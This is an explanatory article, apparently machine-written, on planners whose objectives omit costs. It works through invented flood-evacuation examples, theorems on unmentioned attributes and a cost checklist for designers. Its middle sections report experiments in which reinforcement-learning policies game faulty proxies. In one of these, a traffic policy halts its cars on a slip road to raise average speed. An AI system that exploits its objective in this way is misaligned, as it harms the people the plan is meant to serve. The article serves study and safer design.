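# Planning systems that leave out costs and recommend extreme actions

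## What a planning system is told and what it is not told

A planning system, or planner, is a computer program that uses a model of what each available action does to search for the actions that score best on a stated objective. Companies use planners to route lorries, schedule power stations and set staffing levels, and emergency services can use them to decide who leaves a flood plain, by which road and when. A planner ranks plans only by their score. Harm that the objective does not count has no effect on the ranking, so a plan that causes a great deal of it can still rank first. The planner may therefore recommend drastic actions, such as emptying a whole city, slaughtering healthy herds or sending aircrews on missions that few would survive.

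An *extreme plan* pushes one or more choices to the limit of what the rules allow. Some extreme plans are right, such as evacuating a whole city before certain floods. Anyone who builds a planner or decides whether to act on its output needs to know what goes into it, so that they can tell a sound extreme plan from one recommended only because a cost was left out.

### The parts of a planner

*Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (Hasan and Van Hentenryck, 2020) compares several planners on the Hawkesbury-Nepean flood plain, north-west of Sydney. Its basic model has all the usual parts. The possible actions are to assign each residential zone a route to safety, set how many vehicles leave at each time step, and switch inbound lanes to outbound traffic. To predict the effects of these actions, the model uses a road map in which each road has a travel time, a capacity and an hour at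 which it becomes unusable. The map includes a copy of every junction for each time step, which gives it about 30,000 nodes and 75,000 links.

A constraint is a limit that the plan may not cross, however much crossing it would improve the objective. Here, each zone gets exactly one route, no road carries more than its capacity, and vehicles that enter a junction must leave it. The only objective is to maximise the number of evacuees who reach safety.

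The model is too large to solve whole, so one of the search methods, Benders decomposition, splits it. A master problem picks the routes, and a subproblem works out the best departure times along them. The master problem's score is an upper bound on how many people can get out, and the subproblem's score is a lower bound (both treat vehicles as divisible). If the bounds do not meet, the method adds a constraint that rules out the routes it has just tried, and repeats. None of these steps checks whether the objective is a good one. A better search method only gets closer to the highest possible score on whatever the objective counts.

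The objective in this model has no term for the harm that moving people can cause, such as lost wages, crashes on the way out or a patient's death in transit. It also has no term for ambulances that need an inbound lane, so that lane is protected only if whoever sets up the problem leaves the road off the list of reversible ones. This is defensible for Hasan and Van Hentenryck's purpose, which is to plan how to evacuate a region after somebody has decided to empty it. The same objective would be a poor guide to whether a zone should be evacuated, because every additional evacuee raises the score.

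### Proxy objective, full objective and omitted cost

The *proxy objective* is the objective the planner uses. The *full objective* is everything that matters to the people the plan should serve, whether or not anyone has written it down. An *omitted cost* is a harm or expense that counts in the full objective but is missing from the proxy, so the planner treats it as zero.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses this distinction mathematically. The state of the world has L attributes, all of which the person values, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. The rest are "unmentioned attributes". In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being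 is extremely hard to measure, but ease of measurement does not indicate how much an attribute matters. In the same notation, the Hawkesbury-Nepean objective has J = 1.

The full objective also changes with circumstances. *Flood Evacuation During Pandemic* (2020) describes a planner for floods that arrive during an epidemic, when a crowded shelter spreads infection. The planner has a goal for each village, to move more people, and a goal for each shelter, to reduce infections. In most cases it could hold the worst shelter to 40 infections. A designer working a few years earlier would have had little reason to include infections in shelters.

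*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates. Any check for differences between a planner's proxy and the full objective therefore has to come from outside the planner.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a *side effect* as any change in the real world that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Side effects can be harmless or even welcome, so the term covers more than omitted costs.

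Klassen and colleagues also discuss why people write incomplete goals. When the same person builds the model and writes the goal by hand, the two tend to match, because describing what a robot can bump into makes that person think about objects such as vases. When the model is learned from data, the person writing the goal may not have thought about such objects, or may not know which features the model contains. Untrained users may expect the machine to infer obvious requirements, such as not injuring anyone, as another person would.

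*AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with incomplete or unclear instructions. When a constraint was missing rather than ambiguous, the agents completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks, but compliance with the constraint fell by 41.9 points, and every run that finished broke it. That 100% violation rate probably depends partly on which constraints the benchmark uses. Still, someone who looked only at the completion rate would have concluded that the agents had improved.

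*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) had language models write the planning problem in PDDL, a standard planning language. In a problem about making a chocolate cake in five steps, the goal included the effect of the last step but not the effects of the first four, so the planner could skip those four steps. The same kind of omission appeared in 99.5% of the problems written this way.

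### Four gaps in an objective

An objective can fall short of the full objective in four ways: it can leave out a cost, give a cost too little weight, use a poor measure of the right thing, or count a cost over too small an area, period or population. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the errors that language models make when they turn a written problem into an optimisation model, and includes examples of all four ways.

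When a cost is left out of a planning model, the model applies no penalty to the behaviour that causes it. In Li and colleagues' example, a staffing model should include the costs of hiring, firing and wages. If the firing cost is left out, the model may recommend repeatedly firing and rehiring the same workers to adjust capacity. A flood-planning model might leave out deaths during the move.

A formula can include a term but give it too little weight. A factory model that adds production cost in money to emissions in tons, each with a weight of 1, in effect prices a ton of carbon at one unit of currency. This error is easier to miss in a review than a missing term, because a reader who checks that emissions appear in the formula will find them.

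A poor measure replaces the real goal with something that usually rises and falls with it. Li and colleagues describe a refrigerated delivery fleet whose managers want to keep the longest route short, so that no load warms up. The model minimises total distance instead, and total distance can fall while the longest route gets longer. The measure "evacuees who reach safety" has the same problem if the purpose is to save lives, since a family moved off a dry hill counts as much as one moved off the river bank.

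The remaining gap is that a system may count only some of the harm it is meant to limit. An airline wants to limit delay across all its flights after a disruption, but its model sums delay only over flights that leave from its base, so a plan can delay every other flight without raising the total. The same gap exists in a flood planner that stops counting deaths when the buses arrive, or that counts effects on residents of the flood plain but not on the towns that must house them.

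The categories sometimes overlap, since giving a cost a weight of zero omits it, but the repairs differ. Fixing an omission means adding a term for the missing cost, while fixing a poor measure means replacing it. Correcting a weight requires an argument about values, and widening a range that is too narrow requires more data of a kind the planner already uses.

A planning system can still account for a cost missing from its objective if a constraint covers it, such as a rule that no intensive-care patient moves unless a bed is available at the destination. Replacing such a rule with a penalty in the objective can weaken that protection. Li and colleagues give the example of a chemical tank whose stock must never fall below a safety line. If the model penalizes crossing the line instead of forbidding it, and the penalty is too small, the lowest-cost plan will cross the line.

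Operations-research experts labelled 6,292 optimization models that language models had written for Li and colleagues' benchmark. They found errors in the objective in only 92 of them, compared with errors in the constraints in 571. However, the experts judged each model against the written problem, so a cost missing from the problem itself would not count as an error. A correct final answer is also weak evidence that a model is sound. Among models that reached the correct optimal value, the experts found structural errors at rates of up to 31.1% for some language models.

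### Wrong objectives and wrong predictions

A planner can also recommend something bad because its model of the world is wrong. The water may rise faster than forecast, or a bridge on the map may have closed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models, distinguishes the two faults. In a specification error, the criterion that ranks the plans omits the hazard, so planning can fail even if every prediction is accurate. In cost underestimation, the criterion includes the hazard, but the prediction understates it.

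*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives one example of a missing cost and one of missing knowledge. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak people on the pavement, because nobody gave soaking pedestrians a cost. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Their objective of not hitting obstacles was fine, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a bird, and the fix was to add that knowledge.

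Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Suppose a flood planner recommends moving patients, and many of them die during the move. If the planner predicted those deaths correctly but its objective had no term for them, the fault is an omitted cost. If the objective had the term but the planner predicted only a tenth of the deaths, the fault is in the model or, earlier, in the data. If the prediction was right and the objective had the term, but the penalty for each death was too small to change the plan, the fault is in the weight. Better river measurements would not fix an omitted cost or a penalty that is too small.

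A side effect can be missing from both the model and the goal. Klassen and colleagues point out that a model may lack the vocabulary to represent a side effect, in which case nobody can directly make avoiding it part of the goal. The Hawkesbury-Nepean model, for example, counts vehicles but not patients, so someone would have to add patients to it before anyone could penalize plans for deaths in transit.

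### An invented flood

In this invented example, a river threatens ten zones of 10,000 people each. Evacuating zone 1 avoids 10 expected deaths. This number is an average over many similar floods, so it can be a fraction. Evacuating zone 2, which lies a little higher, avoids 5, and each later zone avoids half as many as the one before, down to about 0.02 for zone 10. The planner chooses how many zones to evacuate, starting from the river. The forecast stays the same throughout, and only the planner's objective changes.

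If the objective counts only flood deaths, evacuating a zone carries no penalty. Evacuating each zone prevents some fraction of a death on average, so the planner evacuates all ten.

Now suppose that the move itself causes 0.5 deaths per zone. Emptying a zone is then worthwhile only if it avoids more than 0.5 deaths. Emptying zone 5 avoids 0.625 deaths and emptying zone 6 avoids about 0.31, so the planner empties five zones.

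Half a death among 10,000 people is a plausible figure. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, studied three nursing homes that evacuated in haste after the nuclear accident of 2011. They estimated that the move reduced the 191 residents' life expectancy by a total of 11,000 person-days, or about 58 days each. They estimated that residents and staff together would have lost 5,800 person-days if they had stayed and each received 100 millisieverts of radiation in the first year, the top of the international reference range for emergencies. They chose their assumptions to avoid overstating the risk of evacuating.

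*Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, another Fukushima study, cites similar evidence from four hurricanes, in which evacuation raised long-stay residents' probability of dying within 90 days from 2.7% to 5.3%. Evacuating twenty such residents would alone account for the half death. The risk is presumably far lower for healthy adults, so the right figure for a real zone depends heavily on who lives there.

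Moving people also costs money. If evacuating each zone costs $10 million, or $1,000 a person, and the planner's owners value a statistical life (the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death) at $10 million, the money adds one death-equivalent to the cost of each zone, bringing the total to 1.5. Evacuating zone 3 avoids 2.5 expected deaths, which exceeds that total, but evacuating zone 4 avoids only 1.25, so the planner evacuates three zones.

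Each of the three plans is the best possible for the objective that produced it. Comparing them requires a common measure, which here is the full cost of 1.5 per zone.

| Plan | Cost per zone in the objective that produced it | Flood deaths avoided | Full cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zones | 0 | 19.98 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Five zones | 0.5 | 19.38 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Three zones | 1.5 | 17.50 | 4.5 | 13.0 |

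The ten-zone plan has a regret of 8.0 death-equivalents, meaning it is that much worse than the best plan. Most of the waste is in the five zones furthest from the river, where moving 50,000 people avoids 0.6 of a death at a full cost of 7.5 death-equivalents. The objective that produces the five-zone plan still leaves out two-thirds of the cost, but that plan eliminates nearly seven-eighths of the regret. A badly incomplete objective can still produce a decent plan if the part it includes is enough to rule out the most wasteful actions.

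The ten-zone plan also beats doing nothing, by 5.0. If the only choice were between emptying every zone and emptying none, the planner with the defective objective would have chosen correctly. Omitting a cost does not always make a plan worse than no plan. In this flood, that would happen only if the full cost per zone exceeded the break-even value of about 2.

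## Why a missing cost pushes the plan to an extreme

Many planning models are linear, meaning that each extra unit of an action adds the same amount to the score, no matter how many units the plan already has. A linear model with limited choices always has a best plan at a corner of the region its constraints allow, so removing a cost can make the recommendation jump from one corner to another. Plans are more moderate when each extra unit costs more than the last, but a planner that ignores such a cost can make just as large an error.

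### Linear objectives and corners

The constraints of a linear model are straight lines, or flat surfaces if there are more than two choices, so they enclose a region with edges and corners. If a small change to a plan inside that region raises the score, repeating the change raises it again by the same amount, so the planner can keep raising the score until it meets a constraint. It can then move along the constraint, in whichever direction raises the score, until it meets another. With two choices, it stops at a corner. If all points along an edge score the same, the corners at its ends are as good as any point between them.

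Suppose a flood threatens a town of 100,000 people, and buses can take residents out of town or to raised refuges inside it. Let x be the number who leave town and y the number who go to refuges, both in tens of thousands, so x + y ≤ 10. Moving 10,000 people takes two units of bus time if they leave town and one if they go to a refuge. The buses have 16 units before the water arrives, so 2x + y ≤ 16. The region of possible plans has corners at (0, 0), where nobody moves, and at (8, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10).

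Taking 10,000 people out of town avoids 10 expected deaths, and taking them to refuges avoids 4. The trip out of town also does harm, through crashes, lost wages and patients who deteriorate on the way. We write this harm as c death-equivalents per 10,000 people and treat the shorter trip to a refuge as harmless. If x and y are the numbers of people sent out of town and to refuges, in tens of thousands, the full objective is (10 − c)x + 4y. A planner that leaves out the harm maximises 10x + 4y.

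That planner scores the three corners at 80, 76 and 40. It recommends (8, 0), so 80,000 people leave, the refuges are empty and the other 20,000 stay at home. If c is really 3, the corners are worth 56, 58 and 40, and the best plan sends 60,000 people out of town and 40,000 to refuges. If c is 7, the corners are worth 24, 34 and 40, and nobody should leave town.

The best plan changes at only two break-even values, c = 2 and c = 6. Below 2, leaving out the cost makes no difference. Raising c from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the instructions for 40,000 people, although the two plans are almost equally good near c = 2. The regret from choosing (8, 0) then grows with c, from 2 death-equivalents when c is 3 to 8 when it is 6 and 16 when it is 7.

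### Costs that rise ever faster

Roads jam as more buses use them, so the harm per trip may grow with the number of trips. If the total harm is x² instead of cx, the first group of 10,000 to leave town adds 1 to the harm, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. Sending a group out of town instead of to a refuge avoids 6 more deaths, so it is worthwhile for the third group but not for the fourth. The best plan sends 30,000 people out and 70,000 to refuges, which lies partway along an edge of the region. The plan also changes gradually with the harm. If the harm were a fifth greater at every level, the planner would send out 25,000 people instead of 30,000.

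| Plan (out of town / to refuges) | Score with no cost for leaving | Value if c = 3 | Value if c = 7 | Value if the harm is x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 / 0 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 16 |
| 60,000 / 40,000 | 76 | 58 | 34 | 40 |
| 30,000 / 70,000 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 49 |
| 0 / 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A planner that leaves out the curved cost again maximises 10x + 4y and recommends sending 80,000 people out of town. The full value of that plan is 16, compared with 49 for the best plan.

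Plans also stay moderate when each added step brings less benefit than the last. In the ten-zone flood described earlier, a small cost per zone was enough to stop the evacuation halfway.

### Shared resources and unmentioned attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a missing term can push a plan to a limit even when nothing in the model is linear. In their model, people value L attributes, but the proxy includes only J of them. All L attributes draw on the same limited resources, such as money, crews or a reader's attention. A function C(s) measures how heavily a state s draws on those resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C rises strictly with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The planner raises the proxy step by step to its maximum.

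They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. The theorem holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. Suppose the process has settled while some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees capacity that the planner can use to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. The proxy then rises, because it has no term for the loss, so the process could not have settled. In a flood, the planner would reassign every crew whose work the objective does not count, if that crew could help move one more evacuee.

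Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The theorem shows that an omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, but the loss depends on how bad that value is.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Let U(s) be the full utility of a state s. For every utility level u, however low, the set of states that are both possible (C(s) ≤ 0) and worth at least u (U(s) ≥ u) must be compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

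If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy brings full utility down to u or below. This holds whatever search method the planner uses. The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among those with full utility of at least u. Such a state exists because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. If the floor is low enough, the planner can still lower the unmentioned attribute a little from that state and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher proxy score. The highest proxy scores must therefore belong to states with full utility below u.

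Some situations do not meet the condition. Suppose that two attributes are each worth one point per unit and use shared capacity at the same rate. Moving capacity from one to the other never changes the total, so omitting one does no harm. But the condition holds if returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of capacity spent on it. They prove that the set is compact if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, total utility and total capacity use are each sums over the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum capacity. Diminishing returns are common in disaster response. For example, the hundredth ambulance at one hospital does less good than the first.

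### How far an omitted attribute can fall

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, full utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. Raising revenue from 9 to 10 uses 19 of that 100, while raising it from 0 to 1 uses 1. We also assume that no attribute can fall below zero, which is not in the published example.

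The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the planner raises both to about 7.07 and lets the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, which is 29% less than in the best state. More generally, a proxy that includes J of the four attributes gives a total of 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute and 17.3 for three.

The loss may not show at first. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the planner shifts capacity evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, the total first rises to 20, when all four reach 5, and then drops to 14.1. The proxy score, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot has the same shape, with early gains, a plateau and then a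 quick fall. A manager who checked real outcomes only during the early gains would conclude that the proxy was working.

The loss depends on the floor. If a rule keeps diversity and well-being at 3 or more, revenue and engagement quality can reach only 6.4 each, and the total is 18.8. Floors below zero require a different resource constraint, because the current one squares each value, so very low well-being would use up capacity instead of freeing it. If each point below zero instead frees one unit of capacity, and diversity and well-being can each fall to −14, the planner raises revenue and engagement quality to 8 each, and the total is 16 − 28 = −12.

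The same reasoning applies to costs in a disaster plan. A closed school cannot close any further, so a planner that ignores schooling can do only limited damage to it per day. Household debt can get much worse before it reaches a limit, so a planner that ignores debt can do more damage.

### Harmless omissions and correct extremes

Leaving out a cost does not always change the plan. If every plan needs the same control room, counting its cost would lower every score equally and leave the ranking the same. Omitting a cost below its break-even value also leaves the recommendation unchanged, as in the invented town when c is less than 2.

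An omitted attribute may also improve along with the proxy. Evacuating a flood plain early means fewer dangerous boat rescues, so a planner with no term for rescuers' safety may still protect them. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it assumes that every attribute competes for the same capacity. Omitting attributes is also safe when the plan cannot affect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, and the proxy values the others as the full objective does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in full utility.

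An extreme plan can also be correct. When c is 7, the best plan for the town sends everyone to a refuge and nobody away. A planner that included the road harm but set it at 3 would recommend sending some people to a refuge and others away, which looks more balanced but is 6 death-equivalents worse. A linear model recommends a corner whether or not its objective is complete, so a corner plan from such a model is not evidence of a missing cost.

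### Experiments with nine faulty objectives

Theory doesn't establish how often an incomplete proxy does real harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The program learns a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation. The simulators covered road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on a "true reward", which represents the full objective.

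Pan and colleagues mainly asked what happens as the optimiser gets stronger. They varied the number of parameters in the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size, which they call a phase transition.

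| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
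| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Giving a term too little weight lowered true reward in one of four cases, while the other kinds of fault did so in four of five. Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies by hand, so these figures are not failure rates for objectives in general. The results also depend on how the optimiser gets stronger. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training lowered true reward but larger networks did not.

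The traffic simulator is an example of a sudden shift. The program controls some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived, so the average commute became much longer. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. The same could happen to someone who tests a planner with a crude search and then switches to a better search.

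A proxy can cause this kind of failure even if it usually rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs per policy and found that it was positive in most cases where true reward fell.

### The simulated pandemic

The pandemic case comes closest of the nine to simply leaving out a cost. It uses PandemicSimulator, which Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues built to test public-health rules and described in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020). The simulator follows each resident hour by hour between home, work, school and shops, and works out who infects whom. A program plays the government, and each day it can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. These have five stages, from 0 to 4. Stage 4 closes schools, offices, hair salons and non-essential shops and bans gatherings.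 The program receives test results and hospital numbers but not the true number of infections.

Kompella and colleagues' own objective had two main terms. One penalised critically ill patients beyond hospital capacity, and the other penalised restrictions in proportion to the stage number raised to the power 1.5, so that each further stage adds a larger penalty than the one before. They also added a small penalty for changing stage. In their standard town of 1,000 people with 10 hospital beds, one day at stage 4 carries the same penalty as exceeding capacity by 2.5 patients for one day. A critically ill patient who has a bed adds no penalty. They call the scale for restrictions arbitrary and say that real policymakers would have to replace it with real economic costs.

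Pan and colleagues used a proxy objective that combined the number of infections with the severity of restrictions but left out political cost, which was part of the true reward. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The plan was extreme in its timing because it imposed strict rules while hospitals were still quiet. Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection could provoke unrest.

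By contrast, the proxy that gave too little weight to health caused no fall in true reward, possibly because even a small penalty for infections still favors controlling the outbreak. With no political term, nothing discourages the planner from acting before the public sees a reason to. But one pair of proxies cannot establish that underweighting a cost is generally safer than omitting it, and the traffic simulator failed suddenly even though its penalty for lane changes was only too small, not missing.

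### Automatic detectors

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could identify bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. It puts both policies in the same situations and measures how much their choices of action differ, using a standard distance between probability distributions, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger. It then takes the average or range of those differences over a run. One of the researchers had labelled the policies acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

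The test score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The test set for the missing political cost contained 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, or 42 pairs. The detector based on the range of Hellinger distances scored 88.1%, equivalent to ranking 37 pairs correctly. The detector based on average Jensen-Shannon distance scored 45.2%, equivalent to 19 pairs and slightly worse than guessing.

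The order reversed on the traffic proxy that counted speed only near the merge, where the same two detectors scored 57.1% and 74.6%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so someone with a new planner would not know in advance which one to use. These detectors also measure only how unusual a policy is, so they may flag a plan that is unusual because it is better.

### Later tests of the pandemic proxy

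*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reproduced the harm in the same simulator. An ordinary reference policy had a median true reward of −12.26, where higher is better. Training on the full objective raised this to −2.65, but training on the proxy without political cost lowered it to −29.57. Results varied considerably between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.86 for the proxy-trained policies. Training that kept the policy close to the reference policy prevented most of the loss.

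*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also uses the pandemic proxy, but reports a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks kept average restrictions low. Both policies impose strict rules when there is little visible infection, but the one that maintains them does more economic damage. Differences in training or in the weights on the terms might explain why the policies differ.

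These studies support the finding that leaving out the political term lowers true reward in this simulator. They are weaker evidence about real epidemics because they all use the same artificial town and a full objective that researchers wrote. Kompella and colleagues guessed many of the contact rates, and they warn that the simulator would need careful local calibration before it could be used to set policy.

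### Whether political cost should count

The larger networks' plan in Pan and colleagues' experiment did well on infections and restrictions. It counts as a failure only because the true reward includes political cost. Later work has kept that term. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the true reward for the pandemic simulator balances infection severity, political disruption and the smoothness of policy over time.

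Whether a policy in the insulin simulator counts as a failure depends on who writes the full objective. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient with little money, so they made the expected cost of treatment the true reward and health risk the faulty proxy. Using average prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, they found that the larger network's safer treatment cost the patient more overall. Both Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead made the patient's health the true reward and money the proxy. A policy that gives more insulin to reduce risk, which is a failure by Pan and colleagues' definition, may be a success when health is the true reward.

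"Political cost" can mean several things, and the reasons for counting them differ. People who resent early restrictions may stop obeying them, and the model should predict this. PandemicSimulator cannot, because it gives residents a 99% chance of complying in any hour, however unpopular the rules are. Unrest can also injure people and damage property, and strict rules restrict people's freedom. The full objective should include these harms because they fall on the people the plan is meant to serve.

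It is hardest to decide whether to count the risk that a government loses support. One argument against counting it is that doing so rewards delay. Kompella and colleagues show that test results understate infections and lag behind them, so a planner that waits until the danger is obvious to voters will act late, and people may die as a result. The argument for counting it is that governments answer to the public, which may reasonably object to severe measures based on a forecast it cannot check. A government that loses public trust may also be unable to carry out the rest of its plan.

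A designer can avoid some of this dispute by replacing the single political term with separate terms for compliance, unrest and lost freedom. People who are accountable to the public should decide whether a government's own standing deserves any weight beyond those, and the designer should show them how including it changes the plan.

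## Listing the costs before the planner runs

Someone has to notice a cost before anyone can debate whether to count it. A designer can catch many omitted costs by going through the planner's actions one at a time, asking the same five questions about each, and recording how each answer is handled. Starting from the actions instead of the goal helps because an action like "put 10,000 people on buses tonight" brings to mind drivers, crashes and patients on drips, which are easy to miss when thinking about the benefits of "save lives".

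### Five questions about each action

The designer first lists everyone the action affects, including the people who carry it out and people elsewhere who have to cope with the result. The list should separate members of a large group who face different risks. A night in a school hall is a nuisance for a healthy adult, but the hurricane evidence described earlier suggests that moving a long-stay care-home resident can be deadly.

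The designer should next record how far the effects reach and how long they last. A planner can only model a limited area and period, but the designer should trace the effects on each group until they fade. For example, an evacuation can fill the clinics of a town 60 kilometres away, and children may miss a term of school.

The designer then asks which actions can't be undone. Slaughtering a herd is irreversible, unlike sending out buses, which can turn round. A planner that chooses once, using today's forecast, gives no value to keeping a choice open until tomorrow's better forecast. It therefore ranks a reversible and an irreversible action equally if their expected scores are the same.

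Some actions have costs even if the disaster never happens. Suppose that evacuating a zone prevents 5 deaths if the river floods, but does harm equivalent to 1.5 deaths whether it floods or not. Evacuating is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 30%. If the designer gives the planner a single scenario in which the flood is certain, the planner compares 5 with 1.5 and recommends evacuation, however unlikely the flood is.

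The last cost to list is that of switching from the current plan to a new one. It depends on how much the two plans differ, so a designer who considers each plan on its own will miss it. A planner that reruns every hour without this cost may make a family leave home, return and leave again as the forecast changes. Kompella and colleagues' objective for the simulated pandemic includes a small penalty for changing stage, which discourages this kind of repeated switching.

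The designer should ask the same questions about doing nothing. People who stay on a flood plain may lose power, clean water and access to a hospital. If the list covers only the costs of acting, the planner will act too little.

These questions are a practical checklist that has not been validated as a test. They work better when people outside the design team help answer them. British officials failed to arrange such help before the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001.

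### Term, constraint or stated omission

A cost should be a term in the objective if people would accept a little more of it for a large enough gain elsewhere. It should be a constraint if no gain the plan could offer would justify exceeding a certain limit on it. Otherwise, the designer can leave it out, but should say so, explain why, and note which plans the omission makes look better than they are.

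Here is part of such a list for evacuating one zone by bus.

| Answer | Record as | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Some residents die in crashes or because their care stops | Term | Expected deaths, with care-home residents counted separately |
| Ambulances need a way in | Constraint | One inbound lane always stays open |
| Residents lose wages even if the river does not flood | Term | Money, charged in every scenario |
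| Crews have to redeploy when the plan changes | Term | Crew hours for each zone switched |
| Clinics in host towns fill up | Stated omission | No data yet; large evacuations look better than they are |

Making everything a constraint, as a cautious designer might, can make plans worse. Li and colleagues describe a factory whose managers want to fill orders first and then balance the work across production lines as far as possible. A model that requires exactly equal loads may delay deliveries to achieve the balance, or may have no feasible plan. A rule that every host town must take the same number of evacuees could cause similar problems in a flood.

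The cost terms also need checking. In a model that minimises cost, a shortage penalty with a minus sign rewards shortages. If a warehouse model counts the storage cost of its whole stock once for each of ten products, it overstates that cost tenfold. A lorry costs roughly the same to send out whether it is full or half empty, so a model that uses an average cost per tonne underestimates the cost of sending many small loads.

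A longer list can also make a plan worse if it includes costs that don't exist. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a distribution model includes a fee for opening each route, although the written problem has no such fee. The planner then uses fewer routes to avoid the nonexistent fee.

### The base planner and the local population

*Humanitarian Assistance AI*, a training case study produced with Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, contains a clear example of a stated omission. It describes a system for planning a military base abroad from scratch, including accommodation, sanitation, storage, perimeter security and access by road and air. Its goal is to maximise usable facilities while keeping the base easy to expand or scale down. The system draws on US Marine Corps doctrine.

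According to its ethical risk log, the system takes no account of any local population unless it has advance data on the chosen area. Its plans can therefore easily displace residents or leave them worse off. For example, a base is easiest to expand on flat ground near a road, and without that data the planner assigns no penalty to clearing a village there.

Asking the first of the five questions would have brought up these villagers, and the log records them, along with the reason they were left out and the kind of plan that will look too good as a result. But a log entry does not protect anyone if the person using the planner never reads it, and according to the case study, operators may act on a recommendation without knowing its wider effects. The designer should print each recorded omission beside every plan it affects. For a base, a better safeguard would be a constraint that stops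 the planner from running on a site until someone has entered data on who lives there.

The case study then follows an imaginary team designing a planner for relief supplies. The team finds the base planner's entry in a library of earlier uses, works through a primer of what, why, who, where and how questions, and lists everyone the system will affect during its lifetime. In interviews, specialists point out that a water point near woodland may expose women and children to assault if they are the ones who fetch the water. A map of need and population density would not show this cost.

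That example shows how specific the answers have to be. "Local residents" would have been a correct answer to who is affected, but it would not have led anyone to move the water point. The designer also has to ask who will walk to it, by which path and at what time of day. The answers could lead to a constraint on where water points may go, which the designer can set without putting a price on an assault.

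### Objectives written by language models

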